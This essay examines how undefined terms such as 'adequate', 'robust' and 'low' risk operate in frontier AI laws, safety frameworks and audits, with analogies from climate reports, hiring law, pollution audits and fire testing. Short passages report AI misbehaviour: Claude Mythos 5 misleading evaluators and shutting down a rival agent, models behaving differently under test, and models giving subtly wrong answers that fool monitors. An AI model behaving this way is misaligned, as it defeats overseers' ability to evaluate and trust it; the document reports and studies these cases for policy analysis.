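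SB 53 leaves some terms for companies' lawyers to define. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, but doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises in-house lawyers to define such terms for their own companies. The California Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but the examples in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* are "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers.

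### The Carnegie study

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify what the companies claim about risks and about "the effectiveness of those practices". The design is left to companies because AI changes quickly, and governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

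The study lists how detailed safety frameworks should be as one of the choices California makes as it starts to apply the law, and that choice could give meaning to an undefined word such as "adequate". If the state expected each framework to name the tests and results that the word refers to, developers would still write the definitions, but officials could check whether developers had kept to them. If the state accepted general descriptions, it would mostly be checking that developers had followed their own procedures.

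The study presents SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later policies. By the same reasoning, definitions could wait until officials have seen which tests developers use. But the evidence will be hard to compare if each developer uses the same word to report a different test. One of the study's authors has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

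### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have limited residual risk without setting a numerical threshold. Amendments then brought the act close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois share one regulatory template, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions of covered models and companies "materially identical". Under this template, developers in New York describe their own approach to mitigation, much as developers in California do.

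Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires annual independent safety audits of frontier models starting in 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to require them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, repeats California's phrases about the "adequacy" and "effectiveness" of mitigations. An auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and describe any "material deviations". The auditor also assesses the company's "internal controls", which the signed act does not define (DLA Piper, 2026).

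These audits check whether a developer kept its commitments, so their value depends heavily on what it committed to. If a framework requires executives to review whether safeguards are adequate before each release, the auditor can look for the minutes of a meeting. If it requires the upper bound on a model's attack success rate to be at most 1% under a named protocol before release, the auditor can recalculate the bound and may find that the company released a model at 1.06%. A company with a more informative framework therefore runs a greater risk of a bad audit.

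Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but AI evaluators are still developing theirs. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws covering standards for organisations that verify AI systems and a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

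California's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word. The Illinois Senate's text improves on this by giving developers 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. "Reasonable" still requires judgement, but a company couldn't postpone the deadline by defining discovery as the end of its own investigation.

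### Definitions in technical standards

The EU's AI Act leaves some terms for technical standards to define. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing "harmonised" standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In practice, an "appropriate level" of robustness could then mean whatever the standard requires.

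The standards have taken longer than planned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for companies, also treats the benchmarks under Article 15 as still to come. For now, it refers companies to documents such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, which surveys statistical metrics for programs that sort things into categories. A company can use TS 4213 to choose a metric, but still has to decide what score is good enough.

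Existing definitions of robustness are too general to serve as operational definitions. A 2021 ISO/IEC document requires steady performance "under any circumstances". NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary US guide, uses a different ISO/IEC definition, which refers to "a variety of circumstances". A translation program that works well for news, recipes and letters but fails on legal contracts could count as robust under NIST's definition but not under the 2021 one. Neither definition specifies how far performance may fall, so whoever applies it has to decide.

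### The UK plan and the industry's draft scale

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 12 October 2026). It is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers will decide whether to adopt the practices. The institute warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially now that risks appear while a model is still in development.

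Governments are also trying to agree on how to test AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. Common methods would make results easier to compare, even without an agreed pass mark.

More careful wording can help in the meantime. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute summarised its research on publicly downloadable protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training might restore what the filter had kept out. If the institute had called the filtering "robust", readers would not have known about that weakness.

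The industry is working on a scale for failures. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* lists its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
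- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

With a finished scale, a developer could claim that testers had found no jailbreak rated critical, and outsiders would know what the claim meant. Any claim based on the rating would need a date, though, because the rating depends on what help attackers can get elsewhere at the time. A jailbreak scores 0 for added capability if equally good help is available elsewhere, so one with a high score in 2026 could drop to 0 by 2028 because other tools offered equally good help, even if nobody had fixed it.

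### Who decides what each term means

| Term | Source | Definition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate level" of robustness | AI Act, Article 15 | Absent, with harmonised standards in preparation | Usually the provider first, then national authorities and courts |
| "As resilient as possible" | AI Act, Article 15 | Absent | The same |
| "Acceptable" risk | EU code of practice | No common limit; each company writes its own criteria | The company, subject to the AI Office |
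| "Appropriate" safeguards | EU code of practice | Given, without a required result | The company, subject to the AI Office |
| "Adequacy" and "effectiveness" of mitigations | SB 53; the RAISE Act follows the same template | Absent | The developer, or a court if the state sues |
| "Substantially complied" | SB 315 | Absent | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| "Robustness" | ISO/IEC (2021) | Given: steady performance "under any circumstances" | Whoever applies the standard |
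| "Robustness" | NIST (2023) | Given: steady performance under "a variety of circumstances" | Whoever applies the framework |
| Best practice | AI Security Institute's plan | Still to come | Developers, who may adopt it or not |
| Severity of a jailbreak | Frontier Model Forum's draft | Given as four scores from 0 to 3 | Whoever rates the jailbreak |

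## What happens when the assessor decides what the word means

When a law or company policy leaves "adequate" or "acceptable" undefined, whoever applies the word has to decide what it means. Psychologists have measured how much such meanings can differ by studying the words climate scientists use for probabilities.

### "Very likely" in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The IPCC prints these definitions in its reports, but someone who comes across "very likely" in a later chapter may not have seen them.

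In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also look at the panel's table defining its probability words, and others saw a numerical range beside each of those words.

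Without numbers in the sentence, volunteers typically read "very likely" as between 60% and 80%. They also read "very unlikely" as more probable than the IPCC intended, so their readings of both terms were too close to 50%. Individual readings varied widely, partly with volunteers' politics and views on climate change. Access to the table made little difference. Putting a numerical range beside the word brought readings closer to the IPCC's meaning and to one another, whatever the volunteers' views. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

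Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the scale that American intelligence agencies use. With no definitions, 32% of readings matched the scale. Neither a table behind a link nor a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word substantially improved this. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised the figure to 66%, but about a third of readings still didn't match. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the agencies' scale but only "likely" on the IPCC's.

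Experts who write an estimate can disagree about what its words mean as much as their readers do. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

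All of this evidence concerns probability words rather than efficacy terms, but safety reports combine the two. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses "likely to be mitigated" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" on pages 53 and 63, while its definitions begin on page 22. If readers of safety reports behave like Budescu's volunteers, a definition thirty pages earlier will have little effect on how they understand these claims.

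The differences grow when an argument has several steps. Anthropic also considers severe, hidden, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 70%. For that reader, the chance that the misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. A reader who takes the same words to mean 10% and 50%, which the wording also allows, gets 10% × 50%, or 5%, about 17 times as much.

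### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

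The city's rules narrow the phrase. When software is one of several factors, it counts only if it has more weight than any other factor or if the employer uses it to overrule the rest. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to work experience. The law probably doesn't apply, because the score weighs no more than the interview. If the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, the law would apply. Outsiders can't see the weights, and many hiring managers have never written any down.

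*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might have ignored its duty, used no such software, or decided that its software didn't "substantially assist" anyone.

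The audit is a fixed calculation in which the auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.84. The law sets no pass mark, but American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. The software may well have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided, after seeing them, that the law didn't cover their software. An exact calculation gives readers little protection if employers can decide whether it applies to them.

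The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and concluded that it was ineffective. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints and had received very few. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, operators sent about three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

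Weak enforcement could have left much of the paperwork missing even if the law's scope had been clear. But the unclear scope also made enforcement harder, because an official who finds no audit on a company's website must still work out how the company makes hiring decisions before knowing whether it broke the law.

### 780 scores for safety frameworks

Developers of advanced AI have even more discretion, since they choose both their commitments and the wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the commitments of twelve companies and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders could therefore hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

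A company can also remove a definition before it takes effect. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity evaluations. If xAI had kept those thresholds, anyone with the scores could have checked whether the model was over the limit.

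The study's own scores depended on judgement too. The researchers rated each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. The possible scores were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework got 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 25% if it "partially addressed" it and 50% if it "moderately addressed" it. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained.

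The paper's description of its methods does not report how often raters agreed before these discussions, which would show how reliable the scale is. Agreement afterwards is weaker evidence, because people who work together can settle on a score that another team would not have chosen.

Even a high rate of agreement can be partly luck. Suppose two raters each give a low score to 70% of the pairs and a higher score to the other 30%, entirely at random. They will both choose "low" 49% of the time and both choose "higher" 9% of the time, so they will agree on 58% of pairs without reading a word. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

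κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 80% of pairs, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The correction for chance matters in this study because most frameworks scored low on most criteria.

Small disagreements about scoring could change the ranking. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to a company's total, so three such changes could have put OpenAI ahead. The finding that companies generally scored poorly is much less sensitive to these disagreements, because the median was 18% and no plausible set of changes would turn that into a good score.

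Assessors who define the subject differently can give the same developer very different scores. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project counted, since they scored only the written frameworks while others also looked at safety research and model cards. A reader who saw only "Meta's safety score" would not know which of these it covered.

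The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. Anyone who disagrees with a score can find the passage and rate it again, which isn't possible when a developer declares its own safeguards "sufficient".

### Agreement on "low" for different reasons

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* ("Mythos 5 stops at nothing, deceives humans and eliminates rivals"). The change followed tests in which Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and, in one experiment, shut down a competing AI agent. Readers can tell from the ratings that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by how much.

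Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August claim for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

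The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating will last. Suppose, as a simplification, that a misaligned model tries to cause a catastrophe and succeeds only if it is capable enough and the safeguards fail.

| | Model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Chance of success | If capability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low because of capability | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Low because of safeguards | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

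Both models have the same risk today, and an assessor could fairly call it "low". But when a more capable model replaces each one, the risk becomes ten times as high where the safeguards were weak. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's models were closer to the first row, so "low" was a reasonable word for the risk but "mitigated" was a poor one.

METR's two reviews of another risk, that models will speed up AI research dangerously, show a similar split between the verdict and its support. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could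 therefore agree that the risk was "low", an undefined term, and still be unsure whether a model had crossed Anthropic's own threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still told readers that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers therefore have to trust how METR applied an undefined word to evidence they can't see.

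### Why auditors need "suitable criteria"

Accountants have rules against giving an opinion in such circumstances. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters such as companies' emissions reports, requires auditors to check that there are "suitable criteria" for judging the subject before they accept a job. The criteria must also be available to the people who will read the opinion. The standard lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, which a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate" would be unlikely to meet on its own.

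| Characteristic | What it requires | Problem with "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria help readers make decisions | Readers can't tell which risk or type of user the claim covers |
| Completeness | They omit nothing likely to affect those decisions | A developer could leave out persistent attackers |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | One might accept a 5% attack success rate and another only 0.1% |
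| Neutrality | They don't favour a particular result | The developer could choose a test after seeing the scores |
| Understandability | Readers can follow them | Readers would each supply their own meaning |

American attestation standards similarly require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An auditor's personal expectations and experience don't qualify as criteria under the international standard, however expert the auditor is. Without suitable criteria, the auditor normally has to turn the job down.

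An auditor's opinion is useful because it lets readers rely on work they can't repeat. When an auditor concludes that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, an investor can look up the rules, and another auditor with the same records should usually reach the same conclusion. An investor who read an opinion that safeguards are "adequate" would learn only that the auditor was satisfied. The auditor would also risk liability, since anyone harmed later could argue that "adequate" had meant something stricter.

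A company can write its own criteria if they have the five characteristics and readers can see them. An AI developer could therefore ask an auditor to judge its safeguards against a published protocol like the sample definition of "robust to misuse attempts". Frameworks written that way would make the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 easier to carry out.

Where no suitable criteria exist, accountants can perform "agreed-upon procedures" instead. They carry out specified checks and report what they found, without giving an overall opinion. For an AI model, they might report that 1,400 automated attackers tried to get forbidden help and five succeeded. Readers could then decide whether five was too many.

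### What an expert can add

Auditors still use a lot of judgement, and sometimes they must. A common rule of thumb treats an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it is less than 5% of profit. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned auditors not to rely on that figure alone. Suppose analysts expect a profit of $99 million, and a company that earned $98 million reports $100 million. The error is only about 2%, but it hides that the company missed expectations, which investors would want to know. A competent auditor would notice this even though the error is below the 5% threshold.

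Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether an AI company has a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the necessary expertise. Someone who understood the model might quickly spot either problem.

METR's reviewers did something like this when they separated limited capability from effective safeguards. With a checklist that covered only whether the risk was low, they would have recorded a pass. They also drew conclusions from examples that no protocol had specified and that a fixed test of Anthropic's monitoring might have missed.

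Some evaluators doubt that a single standard of sufficiency is currently possible. Conrad Stosz, chair of the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that whether evaluations are sufficient depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who has access (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). When models start to recognise a test, an expert can respond with a new one, but a protocol written a year earlier may keep producing reassuring results.

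Research in other fields suggests some caution about expert judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting health and behaviour, such as whether a patient would recover. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts' experience didn't remove the gap. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

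The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, gave an example of when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often and override the formula when it was right.

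It isn't clear how far these results apply to catastrophic AI risk. The formulas relied on many past cases with known outcomes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The results apply better to the parts of an assessment with frequent, observable outcomes, such as how often a jailbreak works. For those parts, a fixed protocol is likely to beat an assessor's impression. Judging whether the protocol covers the right threats requires someone who can notice relevant facts it leaves out.

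### Time, access and personal ties

The assessor's judgement is also worth less if the assessor depends on the company. NPR described evaluators who work under terms that developers largely set. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the change. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

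A short evaluation limits what a word like "robust" can mean. Four days of testing won't find a jailbreak that takes three weeks to find, so a clean result supports a claim only about faster attackers. If the protocol requires three weeks, the evaluator has to report the test as incomplete, but an evaluator who decides what is enough is under pressure to accept four days.

Money and access create other conflicts of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators who would have employee-like access to Anthropic. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR has disclosed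 that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback, though it revised wording, added clarifications and changed some of its methodology. That is reassuring about this review, but a reader of several such reviews would still need to know whether a company had ever vetoed one.

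Other ties are personal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that during METR's 11-week project at Anthropic, one of the co-authors received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone who receives a similar offer to withdraw from the project. It said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, though it had acknowledged in May that some had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. A METR employee told Mother Jones that the organisation considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures, so it refuses the companies' money and tries to be open about its terms. Researchers who score developers from outside can also have conflicts. The framework study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped to write the framework of G42,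 which came third.

None of these facts shows that an evaluator changed a verdict. METR's criticisms of Anthropic make it hard to believe that METR simply tells the company what it wants to hear. But a case from another industry, where the standard was an exact number, provides good evidence that dependence can badly distort audits.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported about 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that about 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

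The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The numerical limit had not kept the original auditors honest, but it let a second team measure the same chimney and show that the original readings were wrong.

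## The arguments for and against fixed definitions

An argument for giving AI efficacy terms meanings as fixed as Gujarat's pollution limit needs five premises:

1. People act on the words.
2. People read undefined words differently.
3. A definition would narrow the range of readings.
4. Existing tests are good enough to support a definition.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, with independent doubts about them, should be only 59% (0.9⁵) sure that all five are true. But someone who rejects one or two premises can still support a weaker measure, such as requiring developers to publish their tests.

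### Who acts on the words

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the elements they share, including commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has mitigations ready. Under such a policy, a release can depend on whether somebody is willing to call the mitigations "adequate". In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) say that governments increasingly treat published safety claims as evidence when they write policy.

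There is less evidence about everyone else. Most people who use a chatbot probably never open its system card. A hospital might skip its own tests because a developer called the safeguards robust, or it might test anyway. The premise is therefore strongest where a decision, such as a release or a purchase, depends on the word, and weakest for the general public.

### When different readings matter

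The experiments on probability words found wide disagreement, but they didn't cover efficacy terms such as "robust". Researchers could test these terms directly and cheaply by showing several hundred people the sentence "The model's safeguards are robust" and asking how many of 1,000 attacks would succeed. The answers would probably vary greatly, since even specialists disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

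Different readings don't always lead to different decisions. Suppose two people are deciding whether their school should use a chatbot described as "robust". One takes the word to mean that 1% of attacks succeed, and the other takes it to mean 5%. Both would approve the chatbot if the school accepts a success rate of up to 10%, but only the first would if the limit is 2%. An undefined word causes the most harm when the reader's limit falls within the range of possible meanings.

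Whether a definition would narrow that range depends on where it appears. In the probability experiments, a number beside the word helped, but a table elsewhere hardly did. The label from the sample definition, "robust to misuse attempts (1%, Enhanced-Basic)", should therefore work better than "robust" with a definition in an appendix. But "Enhanced-Basic" would mean nothing to most people, and the label leaves out what the 1% is a percentage of. Readers who don't know the test may also take a defined word as a promise about something nobody tested, as American builders and homeowners did with plastic foam.

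### "Self-extinguishing" foam

By the early 1970s, manufacturers were selling polyurethane and polystyrene foam for insulation, wall panels and furniture, and they described some of it as "self-extinguishing". A laboratory test, ASTM D 1692 from the American Society for Testing and Materials, defined the term. A technician laid a small sample flat, lit one end and watched how far it burned. If the flame died before it reached a mark, the foam counted as self-extinguishing.

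The National Materials Advisory Board's *Fire Safety Aspects of Polymeric Materials* (1979) explains why this was a poor guide to real fires, and why a foam that went out on a laboratory bench could burn fiercely on a wall. Plastic keeps burning only if heat from the flame turns more of the solid into gas. On the bench, most of the heat rises away from the sample or radiates to cool surroundings, but in a burning room, hot walls and nearby objects send heat back. In experiments at Factory Mutual, an insurer-owned research company, a stack of wood could burn nearly twice as fast in a ventilated compartment as in the open. At the top of a burning 12-foot plastic wall panel, radiation supplied about 85% of the heat reaching the surface, and the plastic burned three times as fast as at the bottom.

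The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took up the matter in 1973. *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard*, published that August in the trade magazine Materials Engineering, reported that the agency's proposed complaint alleged the ASTM tests were "neither reliable nor accurate" for predicting how plastics burn "under actual fire conditions". According to the FTC's annual report for the year to June 1974, 26 manufacturers agreed to a provisional order. It prohibited deceptive safety claims, required the companies to warn past and future buyers, and created a $5 million research committee to develop reliable tests.

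Most of these small tests began in development laboratories, where chemists wanted a convenient way to compare experimental recipes. The term "self-extinguishing" was useful there because everyone knew what it referred to. A builder who thought it described how a material would behave in a house fire was misled, even though the claim was true under the laboratory's definition.

The definition had narrowed the range of ways chemists interpreted the term, but it had also given builders false confidence. An undefined term such as "fire-safe" might also have misled them, and the FTC would have found it harder to show what was wrong with it. Because the sellers relied on a named test, critics could compare that test with real fires.

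The FTC still allowed claims tied to tests for other products. In the same year as the foam order, it issued a rule for home amplifiers that set minimum test conditions manufacturers had to meet before making certain statements about power output. An amplifier that delivers 50 watts under realistic test conditions can deliver about 50 watts in a living room. Foam behaves differently in a test than in a living room, so the same kind of rule would have failed for foam.

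A warning printed beside a rating can get lost when the rating is reused. The FTC's order required a disclaimer with flame-spread ratings, which describe how quickly fire travels across a material. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration later used such a rating in its recommended fire-safety practices, and a commenter suggested including the disclaimer. The agency declined because the context was different and the disclaimer would not affect its intended use of the rating. It may have been right, but readers of its document saw the rating without the warning. Similarly, a news article could repeat an attack success rate from a system card without the conditions that applied to it.

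Numbers can mislead too. Carlton cigarettes once advertised that ten packs contained less tar than one pack of certain other brands. The figures came from a standard smoking machine that puffed on every cigarette in the same way, but people who switch to a weak cigarette tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more. A complaint in the Federal Trade Commission's *FTC Volume Decision 119* (1995) alleged that smokers of ten packs of Carlton would not necessarily get less tar.

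A test that sends a chatbot one forbidden request at a time has a similar weakness. An attacker can split a forbidden task into twenty harmless-looking questions, and a model that refused every direct request in the test might answer all twenty. The National Materials Advisory Board's remedy was to check small tests against large ones that resembled real fires. AI developers could similarly check whether models that score better under a protocol are also successfully attacked less often after release. They hold most of the data needed for this, so outsiders would depend on their cooperation.

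### Whether the science is ready

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for leaving commitments loose at first. He wrote about companies' risk commitments in general, but the argument also applies to efficacy terms such as "mitigated" and "robust".

He began with industries that measure risk well. Nuclear regulators concentrate on the limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for trials with health outcomes chosen in advance. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so its risks are broader and less clear. To manage the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a company would want to know which steps AI can speed up, for which weapons and which people, and what would stop those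 people. In 2024 there were no incidents to study, no statistics and no dangerous systems to test.

Well-founded answers might therefore be impossible until dangerous systems exist, and by then the risk would already be present. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management. Karnofsky opposed waiting for that maturity before regulating AI, and he also opposed halting AI until then. He wanted companies to develop commitments as they develop software, by releasing an early version, noticing the problems and improving it. The commitments would be vague and poorly justified at first. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

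Holden Karnofsky's own example has the vagueness he defends. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a "tripwire" capability that would trigger extra safeguards: the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Two companies could both adopt this tripwire and disagree about whether a 5% chance is substantial.

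Karnofsky's argument is persuasive for catastrophic risks, where testers can't observe the outcome they care about. No experiment can count how many engineered pandemics a safeguard prevents. The argument is much less persuasive for resistance to jailbreaks, because testers can make thousands of attempts and count the successes. Some of the dangerous models also exist now. OpenAI judges that Astra can break into well-protected computer systems, so testers can attack the safeguards on a model with that ability.

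A provisional definition with a version number and a review date would fit Karnofsky's method better than an undefined word, because people could discover that the definition was wrong. Software companies learn from early releases because the software crashes or customers complain. A commitment to have "adequate" safeguards gives a company little to learn from, since almost no result would show that the company had failed to meet it.

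He could reply that early numbers tend to stay. Health Canada kept its 80% figure for herbicides for two decades, and he warned that even pressure to follow voluntary standards could be "ill-conceived" if it came too soon. That is a good reason to keep early definitions out of statutes. But his suggestion that critics watch how often companies revise could mislead them. xAI revised its framework by removing the specific thresholds, which would have looked like progress in a simple count of revisions.

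A separate worry is that AI tests are becoming less valid. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. This could make a safeguard look better than it is. Panfilov and colleagues found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but are subtly wrong, and that these answers fooled every output monitor the researchers tested. A program that counted them as successful attacks would instead make the safeguard look worse than it is.

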